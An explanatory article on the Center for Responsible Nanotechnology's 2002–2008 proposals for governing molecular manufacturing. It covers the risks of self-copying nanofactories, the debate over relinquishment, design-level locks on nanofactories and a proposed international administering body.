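# The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's proposals for international administration of molecular manufacturing

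## What CRN feared, and why it rejected both a ban and free spread

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN) was a small American think tank that studied the consequences of molecular manufacturing, which nobody had yet built. Chris Phoenix, an inventor, and Mike Treder, a manager with a background in communications companies, founded it in December 2002, with headquarters in New York. In its launch announcement, CRN (2003) described its aim as a world that uses nanotechnology widely and productively while "effective administration" holds back malicious uses. CRN used "administration" to mean the whole system of approving, policing, licensing and distributing the technology and its products.

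Nobody at CRN drew a salary. The founders said in *Revolution in a Box* (Cascio, 2006) that they gave it their time in place of paid careers. Their interviewer, a futurist, also sat on CRN's task force of more than 60 experts. CRN's work probably wound down in late 2008 or soon after. *Mike Treder*, a short biographical note from Aging Analytics, lists Treder as executive director for six years, which runs to about the end of 2008. In October of that year, CRN was still appealing to large corporations to study the subject, in *Underrating the Mid-Range*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, where Treder was also managing director.

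### The nanofactory and the arithmetic of copying

Molecular manufacturing means building products by placing or joining molecules under computer control. The physicist Richard Feynman raised the possibility of atom-by-atom construction in 1959, and the engineer Eric Drexler developed it in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and the more technical *Nanosystems* (1992). CRN had in mind a nanofactory, a closed box perhaps the size of a microwave oven, rather than the trillions of free-floating robots that many people pictured. *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (Phoenix and Treder, 2003) describes nanoscale devices called fabricators, fixed inside the box and dependent on its power supply, that would join molecules into tiny blocks. Other machinery would join those blocks into larger and larger ones until the product was finished.

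A nanofactory could make another nanofactory. Treder (2006) supposed that this would take a day. If every factory copied itself daily, one factory would become 1,024 after ten days, about a million after twenty, and about 1.07 billion after thirty. Phoenix (2002), in *Ethical Administration of Nanotechnology*, imagined a two-pound tabletop model that could copy itself in about an hour from less than a dollar's worth of methanol. At that rate, thirty doublings would take about thirty hours.

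The formula leaves out the supply of feedstock and power. A billion two-pound machines weigh about a million tonnes, so the need for supplies would slow real growth well before that point. But the first dozen doublings are enough to cause trouble. On Phoenix's figure, they turn one factory into 4,096 in half a day, which would give a government used to watching for large industrial plants very little time to notice.

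### The dangers CRN ranked highest

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's 2003 press release, *CRN publishes list of future nanotech dangers*, announced eleven separate risks and described the findings as preliminary. The founders told Cascio that their "biggest concern" was military power. They said a medium-sized nation that alone possessed the technology would become a superpower, and that this prospect would set off arms races and preemptive strikes.

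Mark Gubrud argued in a 1997 paper, which Phoenix and Treder recommended to readers as the best on the topic, that such a race would be less stable than the nuclear one. In the copy kept by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology nonprofit, he argues that nuclear explosives produced a stalemate, whereas self-replicating production (or production fully automated by advanced AI) would reward whichever of two rough equals began rearming first. Once the rearmed forces were in close contact at sea and in space, it would also reward whoever struck first. Nanotechnology Now's *Risks and Benefits of Molecular Manufacturing*, an unsigned page, adds that the weapons would be easier than nuclear bombs to build in secret and harder to stockpile, since they would be obsolete almost at once. Such rapid obsolescence matters because nuclear deterrence depends on an arsenal that keeps its value while unused.

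CRN also wanted to prevent any nation, bloc or corporation from winning the race and gaining a monopoly. Whoever had the technology could build a surveillance system to track the world's entire population, then six billion people. CRN also feared economic disruption from lost jobs in manufacturing, transportation and mineral extraction. Treder thought this disruption could turn violent. In IEET's *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, he noted that China relied on more than $40 billion a year of foreign direct investment, and warned of turmoil once money to buy Chinese goods stopped flowing in.

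Treder argued in IEET's *A Time to Prepare* that attempts at control could also create black markets, and that small nanofactories would be "very easy to smuggle, and fully dangerous". Because nanofactories could copy themselves, a smuggler would need to get only one across a border. Tight control reduces the supply of weapons but raises the risk of monopoly and smuggling. CRN warned on its page about the dangers that no one approach could prevent them all, in a passage that Sass (2006) of the Natural Resources Defense Council quoted.

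Gray goo, the danger that had made nanotechnology notorious, ranked low. The name refers to a hypothetical free-living device that would turn living matter into copies of itself. Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, quotes CRN's list of the five capabilities that a designer would have to pack into one tiny machine:

- mobility, to travel through the environment;
- a shell against chemicals and ultraviolet light;
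- control, meaning a complete set of blueprints and the computers to read them;
- a metabolism that breaks down random chemicals into feedstock;
- fabrication, which turns the feedstock into new machinery.

A nanofactory's fabricators can only fabricate, and they go inert when unplugged. Armies and companies would have little use for free-living machines that replicate, because specialized devices that do not replicate would work better. The remaining people who might want such machines were blackmailers and the kind of hobbyist who releases computer viruses. In 2002 Phoenix thought an accidental gray goo "highly unlikely"; by 2004 CRN's page put the risk of an accident at zero. The later claim is reasonable for factories built on CRN's plan, but it does not cover a laboratory that sets out to build free-living machines.

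### Free spread

Because of these dangers, CRN opposed letting nanofactories spread as personal computers had. An unrestricted nanofactory makes whatever its owner programs it to make, including weapons and more unrestricted nanofactories. A government that let them spread could not easily correct the mistake later, because it would have to find every copy. Phoenix and Treder called such a machine "horrifyingly dangerous in the wrong hands". Phoenix cited a small early example of this kind of danger from 2002, when researchers built infectious polio virus from DNA they had bought over the Internet.

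Cascio put the opposite case to the founders, arguing that wide access lets more people work on defenses. He said that most experts regard open-source software as more secure than proprietary code, and that open access to the SARS virus's genome had led to a treatment. CRN conceded a surprising amount. It replied that even a thousand people or groups with access would create a substantial danger of disaster, and that it was "not certain" that a million or a billion would be very much worse. Compared with a partly closed world in which bootleg factories circulate anyway, an open one "probably would not increase the danger much".

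This concession is awkward because if partial control of who owns a nanofactory achieves so little, control of ownership has to be nearly complete to be worth having. Critics of a ban raised the same difficulty against prohibition. CRN tried to avoid the problem by controlling what the factories would make separately from who could have one.

### The case against giving the technology up

Of the alternatives, CRN worked hardest to refute relinquishment, the decision not to develop a technology because it is too dangerous. Phoenix's first objection was that somebody would develop it anyway. China, Europe and Japan all had nanotechnology programs, and researchers were improving the necessary tools, such as biotechnology and microscopes that can probe single atoms, for other reasons. His other objection was that the benefits were "simply too good to pass up": cleaner manufacturing, environmental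 repair, medical breakthroughs and cheaper access to space. A ban would give up these benefits, which would also be a motive for breaking it.

Robert Freitas, a researcher at the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing in California, also argued that attempts to block research would fail and would slow responsible groups more than others. The world would then face hostile replicators without the defenses those groups might have built.

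Phoenix and Treder added that if people know a machine exists that could supply cheap goods but cannot have it, "pent-up demand" will virtually guarantee a black market and encourage others to build their own. They expected a second, independent project to be far easier than the original and far more dangerous. They therefore concluded that the first nanofactory had to be widely available. This is a good argument against withholding a nanofactory that already exists, but a much weaker one against a ban that takes hold before anyone has built one.

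In *Applying the Precautionary Principle to Nanotechnology*, Treder (2003) also addressed the view that caution alone demands a halt, arguing that two ideas share the name "precautionary principle". The strict form requires inaction whenever action might pose a risk. His example was the scientist Mae-Wan Ho, who wanted the developers of genetically modified crops to prove the crops safe "beyond reasonable doubt". The active form calls for looking for less risky alternatives, choosing them where they exist, and taking responsibility for potential risks. Treder found this form in the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which a lack of full scientific certainty does not excuse delay in preventing serious environmental damage.

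CRN rejected the strict form of the precautionary principle because almost all research carries some risk, and because it leaves out the harm that inaction can do. Treder warned that inaction might leave pressing problems unsolved, allow less responsible people to develop the technology instead, and leave the world with too little understanding of it to cope with misuse. He accepted the active form, which he took to require "the least risky plan that is realistically feasible", and promised that CRN would publicize any safer workable plan anyone proposed.

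A world without nanofactories would be safer from arms races and smuggling than any plan for managing them. Treder left it out of his comparison of "feasible" options only because he thought nobody could enforce a ban. The worry about less responsible developers depends on the same judgment. The active form of the precautionary principle is a sensible test, but it gives no separate reason to reject a ban.

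### Joy, Howard and the replies

Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, made the best-known case for stopping in a 2000 essay in *Wired*. As *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (Reynolds 2003) summarizes it, Joy feared that intelligent machines would outcompete humanity, and concluded that scientists might have to relinquish some lines of research, even if people then died whom better technology would have saved. Joy also answered the argument about lost defenses, telling Freitas that a planetary shield against replicators looked "so outlandishly dangerous that I can't imagine we would attempt to deploy it". This objection is serious, because a shield able to hunt down replicators everywhere would itself be a powerful machine at large in the environment, and losing it might not matter much. By late 2003, though, Joy was saying that these technologies would not stop on their own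 and that "the good guys" needed a head start, which is close to what CRN believed.

In 2002, Sean Howard called in the journal *Disarmament Diplomacy* for an "inner space treaty" to deal with nanotechnology as a means of mass destruction. Treder had argued that no nation would risk letting another develop molecular manufacturing first. That is a strong objection to one country giving up the technology alone, but a weaker one to a treaty under which rivals give it up together and inspect one another.

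Glenn Reynolds, a law professor at the University of Tennessee, compared three regulatory futures: prohibition, confinement to secret military programs, and modest regulation with open civilian research. He saw four obstacles to prohibition. First, a ban is hard to define, since a narrow one would leave everything up to the last step legal, while a broad one would cover chipmaking and much of biotechnology. Second, research is easy to conceal, because the main tools are computers and scanning microscopes that laboratories often build for themselves. Third, requiring advance approval would slow honest research without catching illicit research. Fourth, a ban would have to be perfect, because one that stopped 99.999 percent of research but missed a few projects in rogue states would give those states a monopoly.

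Reynolds thought military secrecy was little better. Under the Atomic Energy Act, some American nuclear information was "born classified". He retells the story of a small company that tried to patent an invention, learned that it included a secret concept for producing fissionable material, and could not lawfully keep access to its own work until its staff had security clearance. He expected secrecy to cause more such trouble in nanotechnology, where knowledge was more widespread, and to make products less reliable. He preferred the third future, modeled on early biotechnology. In 1974, scientists called for a moratorium on certain genetic experiments. Researchers generally observed it until a conference at Asilomar, California, the following year worked out guidelines, which the National Institutes of Health then turned into rules for the research it funded.

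Freitas proposed a policy between a general ban and Reynolds's light regulation. He would outlaw the most dangerous systems, above all replicators that can forage and survive on their own, and permit safe ones under monitoring. A permitted replicator might need instructions broadcast from outside and an ingredient not found in nature, so that it could not reproduce in the wild. He observed that societies already sort technologies this way. Anyone may buy a highway flare, only licensed professionals may use some explosives, and treaties restrict nuclear weapons to a few states.

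Freitas predicts that a ban covering nanofactories will fail, and he recommends a narrower ban on free-living replicators. The narrower ban should be much easier to maintain, because a free-living replicator has little commercial or military value, while a nanofactory would be very valuable to almost anyone. But this ban does little to address CRN's main fear, because a nanofactory that passes every test for safe replication can still make weapons.

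### Must a ban fail?

Reynolds wrote that relinquishment "cannot possibly work". Most of the argument above depends on that claim or one close to it, but the evidence supports only a weaker one. Treder conceded that delay might be possible and that nuclear non-proliferation had been "more or less successful" even though many nations had acquired a nuclear capability, which suggests that imperfect controls can be worth having. Reynolds answered that nanotechnology research, unlike nuclear programs, does not need large plants and rare materials. He granted that telltale equipment would appear as the work matured and objected only that it would appear too late, but this was a guess, since nobody had seen how the technology would develop.

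His favorite precedent also counts partly against him. Biologists did observe their moratorium, but it was short and covered only certain experiments, so it shows that a pause can hold but is little evidence that a permanent ban would.

The difficulty of the engineering may also weaken the argument from perfection, which assumes that a few hidden projects could develop molecular manufacturing. In August 2003 Phoenix saw "very little doubt" that the technology would arrive within three decades, and thought it might take only ten years, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003). Ten years passed without a nanofactory, even though no ban was in force. In 2015 Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, found little consensus on whether the technology was feasible or when, if ever, it might arrive. If open, legal research did not produce a nanofactory, a few concealed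 laboratories would probably have done worse. A ban therefore looks easier to maintain, but also less urgent.

CRN had less to say against a temporary halt. When the ETC Group, a Canadian organization that wanted a moratorium, published a critical report, Treder replied in a statement carried by Nanotechnology Now that the quickest way to spread the benefits was more research, not less. His reply addressed how a pause would delay those benefits, but not whether people would comply with one.

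Phoenix made the better argument against a ban in his 2002 paper, where he predicted that research would be "far easier in the near future" because the tools kept improving. If so, each year of delay would increase the number of groups able to build a nanofactory, and a ban that collapsed after twenty years would leave more competitors than one that collapsed at once. This argument and CRN's proposal for a single early development program both depended on the cost of entry continuing to fall and on a large advantage for whoever arrived first.

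## Building a nanofactory that makes only approved products

As an alternative, CRN proposed a nanofactory that almost anyone could own but that would make only approved products. Phoenix and Treder described it in *Safe Utilization*, which CRN published in January 2003 and revised that December. Reynolds had compared policies on a single scale, from a total ban to no restriction. Phoenix and Treder added a second dimension by treating control of the factories separately from control of their products.

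Phoenix and Treder reasoned that a nanofactory is far more dangerous than nearly everything it makes. Regulators could judge a car from a nanofactory much as they judge cars now. Some products would still need special limits, according to Phoenix and Treder: powerful weapons, objects small enough to become litter or to spy on people undetected, and anything capable of general molecular manufacturing. In the interview *All About Bootstrapping* (Rawstern, 2003), Phoenix predicted bans or controls on anything smaller than a BB pellet, since people might make thousands of cameras the size of sand grains for a few cents.

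If the restrictions work, a copy of the factory is as safe as the original, and owners can make as many copies as they like. Safety then depends on which products the approvers let through. A mistaken approval would usually mean one bad product, which they could withdraw from the catalog. A failure of the restrictions would be much harder to undo.

### One enclosure and one interface

These restrictions are easier to build because the fabricators stay inside the box. There, convergent assembly turns their output into a product by joining small blocks into larger ones in stages. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (Phoenix, 2003) describes a factory about a meter wide. Each fabricator makes a cube 200 nanometers across. Eight of these form a cube twice as wide, eight of the larger cubes form the next size, and after 19 doublings the block is 10.5 centimeters across. The joining needs no chemistry,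 because the blocks lock together when machinery presses them into contact. The finished block can then unfold into something larger than the factory.

The fabricators get their molecules, power and commands from the factory, so anyone who wants a product must use the factory's interface. Phoenix and Treder would put the restrictions in that interface. A 2004 statement carried by Nanotechnology Now compared a robot arm taken out of such a factory to a light bulb pulled from its socket.

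However, a thief who could supply a stolen fabricator with power, feedstock and commands could run it without the factory's interface. In Phoenix's design, building up from one fabricator to a full-size factory would take about 60 different devices, each roughly twice as large as the one before, and close to 40 days even if every device worked the first time. This would stop most thieves but probably not a government laboratory.

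Phoenix also gave each group of about 13,000 fabricators its own computer, so a full-size factory would contain trillions of computers. To keep a single point of control, the designers would have to make sure that none of these computers accepted commands from anywhere else.

### The choice of locks

The simplest way to restrict a nanofactory is to give it a fixed library of safe designs. Phoenix and Treder considered this fairly reliable but not very useful, and they worried that someone could take the factory apart and reprogram the library. They preferred a factory that requests permission from a central controller before each job. The controller could add new designs and attach conditions to them. For example, a medical tool might require a doctor's request, and only the inventor could make a product still under development.

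The factory must also verify that a design comes from the central library. For this, Phoenix and Treder relied on cryptography like that in smart cards and digital cell phones. The library would give each design a digital signature, a number calculated from the design and a secret key. The factory could check the signature but not produce one, and any change to the design would make the check fail. This protects the design well, but it does not protect the factory that checks the signature, and an attacker would have physical possession of the factory.

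Phoenix and Treder suggested keeping each factory continuously connected to a network. A factory that lost contact would permanently disable itself, and a factory under attack would report the attempt in real time. They expected failed attempts to end in "immediate arrest". A physical connection would also reveal each factory's location.

| Lock | What it prevents | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
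| Fixed library | Owners loading new designs | Someone opens the factory and rewrites the library |
| Central permission for each job | Production without approval | An intruder takes over the controller; an outage stops all production |
| Signed designs | Forged or altered designs | Someone steals the secret key or disables the checking circuit |
| Continuous connection | Undetected tampering | A false signal hides the attack; network failures destroy honest owners' factories |
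| Remote shutdown | Further use of a model with a known flaw | Bootleg copies ignore the command; hospitals lose their factories too |
| Tracking devices | Unnoticed movement of factories or products | Smugglers shield or remove the devices |

The continuous connection would do the most to stop a patient attacker with a workshop, but it conflicts with CRN's aim of using nanofactories for emergency aid, often in places where the network would be down. A grace period of a few days would keep those factories working, but it would also give an attacker that time to work unobserved.

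The alarm would also lead to an arrest only if the police were willing to make one. A government that took factories apart in its own laboratories would have little to fear from it, and CRN worried most about military use by governments.

### A wheelchair goes through approval

Suppose an engineer designs a powered wheelchair that can climb stairs. She works with blocks rather than individual atoms. Each block is 1,000 atoms on a side, or a billion atoms in all, and is several times smaller than a bacterium. Some blocks are solid diamond, while others contain motors or parts of a computer. In Phoenix's factory, where the blocks are slightly larger, a 10.5-centimeter cube holds 144 quadrillion of them. Because there are so many blocks, she specifies most of the chair as repeating patterns, such as a frame material with strain sensors at regular intervals.

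Software then checks the design's energy and power, its mechanical strength and the amount of computing power it contains. A toy robot from a child-safe design kit might need no other check. The wheelchair stores enough energy to lift an adult up a staircase, so its designer would probably need an engineering certificate. Human reviewers would also assess its safety, as the US Food and Drug Administration or Underwriters Laboratories might today. Until they finish, only the designer can make prototypes.

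Next she sets the license terms, such as a fee per chair or free use. Governments can add local restrictions, and the library tags the file with the places where factories may make the chair. The design then goes into a global catalog. When a customer orders a chair, the controller checks the payment and the factory's location, the factory verifies the signed design, and production begins.

This process could be quick, since Phoenix and Treder expected software to approve many products without human help. But software can measure a design's energy and computing power more easily than it can identify its purpose. Phoenix told Rawstern that someone would have to make sure an innocent-looking product did not contain a "nasty surprise". The wheelchair could pass every test with nothing hidden in it and still become dangerous if its owner later changed its software or put its motors into a weapon.

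### Why the blocks should not add up to a factory

Phoenix and Treder thought that a designer able to arrange billions of tiny machines would still be unable to build another nanofactory, for two reasons. The blocks would be too big to manipulate molecules or take part in biochemical reactions, and no block would contain machinery for mechanochemistry, which means making and breaking chemical bonds by mechanical motion. Just as a robot arm built from Lego cannot mold new bricks, a machine made of diamond blocks could lift, cut and calculate but could not make the molecular parts of a fabricator.

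The size of the blocks provides little of this protection. Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher, had proposed a complete self-copying machine of about half a billion atoms, and Phoenix noted that it would fit inside one 200-nanometer block. The library would have to keep blocks containing fabricators away from ordinary designers. It could not omit them, because any owner may copy the nanofactory, and its design contains many of them. Every factory would need access to these blocks, the most dangerous in the catalog, but only to build a complete restricted nanofactory.

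Large machines can also handle atoms. CRN told Cascio that researchers in Japan had been using scanning probe microscopes since 1994 to move individual silicon atoms and bond them into place. A designer might be able to build such a microscope from approved motors, sensors and a sharp tip. One microscope placing an atom per second would take about 16 years to place half a billion, but a nanofactory could make thousands of microscopes to share the work.

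Phoenix and Treder wanted careful control, even during design, of any product that can manipulate chemicals or work mechanically at the nanoscale. That rule would cover the microscope if the reviewers recognized the danger. It would also cover some products CRN wanted. CRN told Cascio that the best way for nanofactories to make medicines might be to first build fluidic systems for traditional chemistry, so the reviewers would have to approve some machines that handle molecules and refuse others.

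### The cost of one breach

Phoenix and Treder concluded that technologies already in use could apparently make the controls "virtually unbreakable". Their evidence was mostly about securing messages, and the controls would have to meet a much higher standard because a single unrestricted factory could copy itself. If a billion restricted factories were in use, and each had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of having its controls broken in a given year, the probability of at least one breach that year would be 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10⁹), or about 63 percent. In practice the chances would not be independent, because a method that broke the controls on one factory would probably work on every factory of the same model.

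If the broken factory and its copies each made one copy a day, there would be 128 unrestricted factories after 7 days and 16,384 after 14. Remote shutdown would not stop them, because whoever made the copies would leave that feature out. The police would have to find every one. A search that found 99.9 percent of the 16,384 would miss about 16, and those could multiply back to 16,384 in ten days.

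Phoenix's design allows even faster copying. He thought a production cycle of three hours was plausible, and a factory would need three or four cycles to copy itself. At that rate, one factory would become 16,384 in five to seven days.

Electricity would be a serious obstacle, though. By Phoenix's figures, an eight-kilogram factory would take about 2,000 kilowatt-hours to make. Making one in a day would require an average of 83 kilowatts, more than an ordinary house connection can supply. At 10 kilowatts, each copy would take more than eight days. Even if the smugglers had enough power, making 8,192 factories on the fourteenth day would use about two-thirds of a large power plant's output that day, which somebody would probably notice. The 64 factories made on the seventh day would be much easier to hide. Phoenix expected later designs to save "orders of magnitude of power", so this obstacle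 might not last.

Others doubted that copying would be so fast. A blogger, selenite0, thought that Phoenix's basic design could work but would need a lot of supporting infrastructure and could not duplicate itself quickly. The Foresight Institute's *The first nanofactories* predicted expensive, experimental machines that would need thousands of steps by skilled scientists and would be "very lucky to replicate themselves before they break down". If so, an early breach would do little harm, but the machines would also be of little use to the public. CRN planned factories reliable enough for home use, which smugglers could rely on too.

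### The copy-protection objection

Cascio compared controls on nanofactories to technical limits on copying films and software. He said those limits stop ordinary people, including those making a legitimate backup, but do little to stop professional pirates from selling thousands of copies on the street. He expected nanofactory controls to be "only marginally-effective, at best", and to drive the worst uses underground while preventing ordinary owners from doing harmless and useful things.

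CRN replied that it would be premature to dismiss all top-down regulation. It acknowledged that regulation would mean losing significant opportunities, but said that some regulation might be worth having because so many kinds of harm were possible. It thought society would probably have to give up particular dangerous uses while keeping the rest, though this would be hard with such a general-purpose technology. It wanted a mixture of top-down and "emergent" approaches.

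This is a reasonable defense of regulation, but it does not explain why a nanofactory's lock would hold when copy protection had not. Elsewhere in the interview, CRN was much less confident than "virtually unbreakable" suggests, saying it would be easy to make unrestricted production a crime and "far more difficult to prevent it".

CRN could have pointed out that a nanofactory can deliver a product without showing its owner the blueprint, whereas a film has to appear on a screen, where a viewer can record it. The lock would therefore expose less than film copy protection does. It would also have to be far more reliable, because one unlocked nanofactory could build more unlocked nanofactories.

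### Safety without a lock

Phoenix and Drexler addressed the narrower problem of runaway copying in "Safe exponential manufacturing", a 2004 paper in the journal *Nanotechnology*. In passages quoted by Freitas, they argued that productive nanofactories could be "inherently safe" from it because the machines would not need to move about, use natural resources or undergo gradual mutation. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) said the message was that systems without self-replicating machines are simpler and more efficient.

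This kind of safety comes from what the machinery lacks, so it does not depend on secret keys or an honest controller. But it protects against accidents, whereas CRN's lock was meant to stop people from misusing the factory. Treder wrote in *Nanofactory Design Study Prompts Concern*, "The factories can't run amok, but the people using them might." Phoenix and Drexler also regarded weapons as the greater problem and left them to arms control.

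A 2006 proposal based on nanoblocks used a similar idea to prevent misuse. Secure plants would make the blocks, and the user's home machine would only join them, so it could not build from individual atoms. Phoenix's design suggests that this division is feasible, since only the fabricators do chemistry. The home machine might also be fast, because joining the blocks takes seconds while making them takes hours. Keeping the blocks clean during delivery could be difficult.

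*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes a comparable system in which robotic arms build more arms, doubling from 1 to 2 to 4 and so on. The book calls this system "inherently safe" because the arms need manufactured parts, power and control signals from outside.

If a home machine built its products from nanoblocks, breaking its lock would do much less damage. The machine could not make a fabricator, and it could copy itself only while somebody supplied more blocks. The block supply would also be a convenient place to regulate use. Michael Anissimov, a writer on nanotechnology, suggested giving each user a personal budget of matter and energy that varied with the user's profession and the type of product. Movanet (2007), in *Nanofactory licensing*, replied that matter would be easier to control than energy if it came in blocks, because people could generate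 their own power.

The nanoblocks proposal guards against the spread of unrestricted factories better than CRN's lock does, but it gives up some of what made nanofactories attractive, because users would depend on deliveries of blocks and could not make products from simple chemicals wherever they were. The proposal would also do little about weapons, because a weapon needs only the same motors, computers and structural blocks as a wheelchair. People would still have to approve designs and guard the plants that made the blocks.

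## Setting up joint international development and a body to administer it

CRN wanted an international body to employ the people who would approve designs, guard the library's secret keys and send the police when a nanofactory signaled an attack. It wanted this body ready before anyone had a working nanofactory, and hoped that rival governments would develop the first one together.

### One program for every country

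Treder argued for a joint program in a July 2005 talk, which *The Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology* printed in 2006. "In an ideal world," he said, a single program appeared to be the safest solution. All countries would develop molecular manufacturing together under rules that bound them all, which would avoid an arms race. He wanted the program to move quickly because people would understand the dangers sooner and because the benefits could save or improve millions of lives.

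A joint program removes the fear of a rival's breakthrough only if every serious rival joins and none keeps a separate laboratory at home. It would also teach scientists from every member country how to build a nanofactory, and a government that later withdrew would keep that knowledge. Since CRN ranked war as the greatest danger, spreading the knowledge is probably a risk worth taking to reduce that fear, but only if members can check on one another, and Treder did not explain how they would.

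A 2013 report from the Oxford Martin School at Oxford University also favored open international development. Openness makes it harder for anyone to keep a secret lead, but it also makes the results easier for outsiders to copy. A program like the one CRN proposed would therefore have to design safeguards against misuse while it designed the factory.

Treder argued that no country could keep nanofactories out on its own, because a traveler could carry one the size of a penny across the border and use it to build larger ones. Phoenix (2005), in *Developing Molecular Manufacturing*, thought a nanofactory might be able to build another twice its own weight in a day. If each new factory did so, a smuggler who started with one weighing 2.5 grams, like an American penny, would have a ten-kilogram factory after twelve days, slightly heavier than Phoenix's full-size design.

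This is a strong argument against relying on a national ban. It is a weaker argument against CRN's lock, since a smuggled restricted nanofactory would still build only approved designs. The danger would come from a country that built nanofactories without locks, because they could be smuggled anywhere, and every other country's safety would then depend on the country with the weakest rules.

Treder therefore wanted international agreements in place before the technology arrived. Governments would first have to understand the risks, then write policies acceptable to groups with conflicting aims, and then create institutions or persuade existing ones to carry out the policies. He feared this would take longer than developing the technology. He also expected last-minute rules to make matters worse, since fixing one problem could worsen another.

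### From one organization to several

Phoenix had sketched an administering body some years earlier in a Foresight Institute forum post, *Administering Nanotechnology*, after working on the idea with Robert Chappell. The post is undated but probably predates November 2002, when Phoenix published a paper on the ideas behind it, because he says in the post that he has yet to write an article on them.

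Phoenix proposed an "interlateral organization" with three branches, each representing a different way of running things. Each branch would work out its own answer to any policy question, and then the three would compromise. The organization would watch for independent development, inspect military programs, certify products and their developers, and promote research. It would also settle political disputes, such as whether to release designs for making psychoactive drugs or birth control. Phoenix wanted just enough regulation for reasonable safety, because too much would encourage a black market or independent military development.

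Two of the branches came from *Systems of Survival*, a book by the writer Jane Jacobs about the moral rules of government and trade. Jacobs described Guardian rules, which suit armies and police forces, and Commercial rules, which suit business. In his November paper, Phoenix (2002), in *Three Systems Of Ethics For Diverse Applications*, added Information rules, drawing on several other authors and on the habits of programmers who give their work away. (Treder's 2005 talk credits Jacobs with all three.)

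Phoenix matched each system to a kind of exchange. A thief who steals a car gains only what the owner loses. When a farmer with spare wheat trades with one who has spare eggs, both gain. A programmer who gives away software still has it, and any number of people can use it. Phoenix called this last case "unlimited-sum" and expected nanofactories to extend it from software to physical goods.

| System | Typical rules | Work under Phoenix's plan | What he feared if it dominated |
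|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | Be loyal; shun trading; use force and deception when necessary | Stop dangerous uses and regulate products | Repression and a black market |
| Commercial | Be honest; compete; respect contracts | Develop products and pay for much of the system | Neglect of people who cannot pay and of hidden costs |
| Information | Publish; share; credit authors | Improve the factories and give away designs | Too little caution about dangerous designs |

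Jacobs warned that mixing the rules produces "monstrous moral hybrids". Her example was a police department that paid officers a bonus for each arrest to improve efficiency, which led to many false arrests. Phoenix concluded that no organization could follow all three sets of rules. An organization that switched between them would leave even its own members unsure what to expect.

By December 2002, Phoenix had also lost confidence in separate branches. He wrote in *Ethical Administration of Nanotechnology* that even keeping several branches within one organization would be difficult, because leading a Guardian group is so different from leading the others. He wanted several organizations with clear lines of responsibility, working on a shared network of nanofactories. His model was the Internet, which a government agency created, companies helped pay for and hobbyists improved. Guardian organizations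 would regulate the nanofactory network, companies would charge tolls, and Information groups would improve the factories and their products.

The police example shows that mixing incentives can do harm, but not that a single organization must mix them. The US government runs an army and also funds scientists who publish their results. Phoenix had compared his three branches to that government's checks and balances, so his reason for abandoning them is not very strong.

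Treder presented a version of the three systems at a 2003 conference in Darmstadt, Germany. Extracts on a Finnish blog, *Kolme systeemiä* (2005), describe the systems as taking, trading and sharing, and again argue that each needs the other two. On October 21, 2003, in *CRN Issues Call for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003), the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology turned the idea into a public demand for a special administrative system, saying that no existing body could manage all the benefits and risks. "We don't need it today," Treder said, but he added that it would take time to create.

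CRN never quite settled whether the administration should be one body or several. In IEET's *Does 10% = Halfway?* (2005), Treder wrote that no single organization could create a full policy, but that separate efforts would interfere with each other and leave some risks unaddressed. In *Nanotechnology and the Potential for Global Governance* (2008), he asked how to create a "single, trustworthy, international administration". These statements are compatible if the administration consists of several organizations under common rules. But somebody would then have to draw the boundaries between them and settle their disputes, and Phoenix did not say who. He doubted that governments, which usually do this, understood the limits of their own rules.

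### What the plan left out

Phoenix asked the forum's readers to help fill in the many missing details. He wanted the Guardian branch to include representatives from every major industrial country and from as many other countries as would join. He pictured the Commercial branch as something like a big consortium, and thought that it or a separate body alongside it would have to control how nanotechnology was deployed. He did not say who would choose the Information branch's members, how many votes a country would have, or what would happen if two branches agreed and the third refused.

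Funding the system was another difficulty. Phoenix expected companies to pay for much of it, partly through tolls. But he also wanted freely designed products to carry little or no added cost, because charges would encourage people to get illicit factories. Tolls would therefore bring in less as the free designs became more successful.

The breadth of the organization's work could also have prevented governments from agreeing to create it. *International Regulatory Regimes for Nanotechnology*, a preliminary draft from around 2005 by Abbott, Gopalan and other legal scholars, describes a United Nations attempt to ban human cloning. States widely agreed on banning the cloning of babies, but negotiations broke down over whether to also ban the cloning of embryos for medical research. The General Assembly eventually passed a nonbinding resolution by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Phoenix's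 organization would have taken on birth control, drugs, patents and military inspections together. A treaty limited to unrestricted nanofactories would have had a better chance, though it would have left much of CRN's program to national governments.

### Inspections and states that refuse

The same draft compares treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Abbott and colleagues cite CRN on the risks but do not assess its plan, though their comparison is useful for judging that plan.

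They found that arms-control treaties generally work better with a formal oversight body. The nuclear and chemical treaties have inspectorates, while the biological treaty has none and has been poorly monitored. This supports CRN's demand for a permanent institution. They also thought offers of peaceful technology had helped persuade developing countries to join the nuclear and biological treaties. CRN could have made an unusually attractive offer, because each member would receive factories that could make cheap goods and more factories.

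Verification is harder when a technology has both peaceful and military uses. The biological weapons treaty restricts research according to its purpose, which inspectors cannot easily determine, and companies resist inspections that might expose their secrets. CRN's lock would help because inspectors could test whether a nanofactory accepted unapproved designs without having to guess its owner's intentions. But they would first have to find the nanofactory, and one the size of a penny is much easier to hide than a uranium plant.

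Inspectors would also have to find a hidden factory quickly. Mark Gubrud had argued that whichever rival began rearming first would gain the advantage. A factory that could copy itself daily could double about thirty times between monthly inspections, if it had enough power and materials. *Transnational Models for Regulation of Nanotechnology* (Marchant and Sylvester, 2006) cites Gubrud and the physicist Jürgen Altmann on military nanotechnology, as well as CRN's research. CRN listed inspections among the body's tasks, but it did not say how often inspectors would visit, what they could open or how they would search for undeclared factories.

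It also did not settle whether armies could keep unrestricted nanofactories. The nuclear treaty lets five countries keep weapons that it forbids to others, and Abbott and colleagues describe the resentment this has caused. They suggest negotiating a nanotechnology weapons treaty before anyone has the weapons, or else requiring early owners to give them up. A government that already had a lead would have much less reason to bargain it away, which is probably the best argument for Treder's insistence on early rules.

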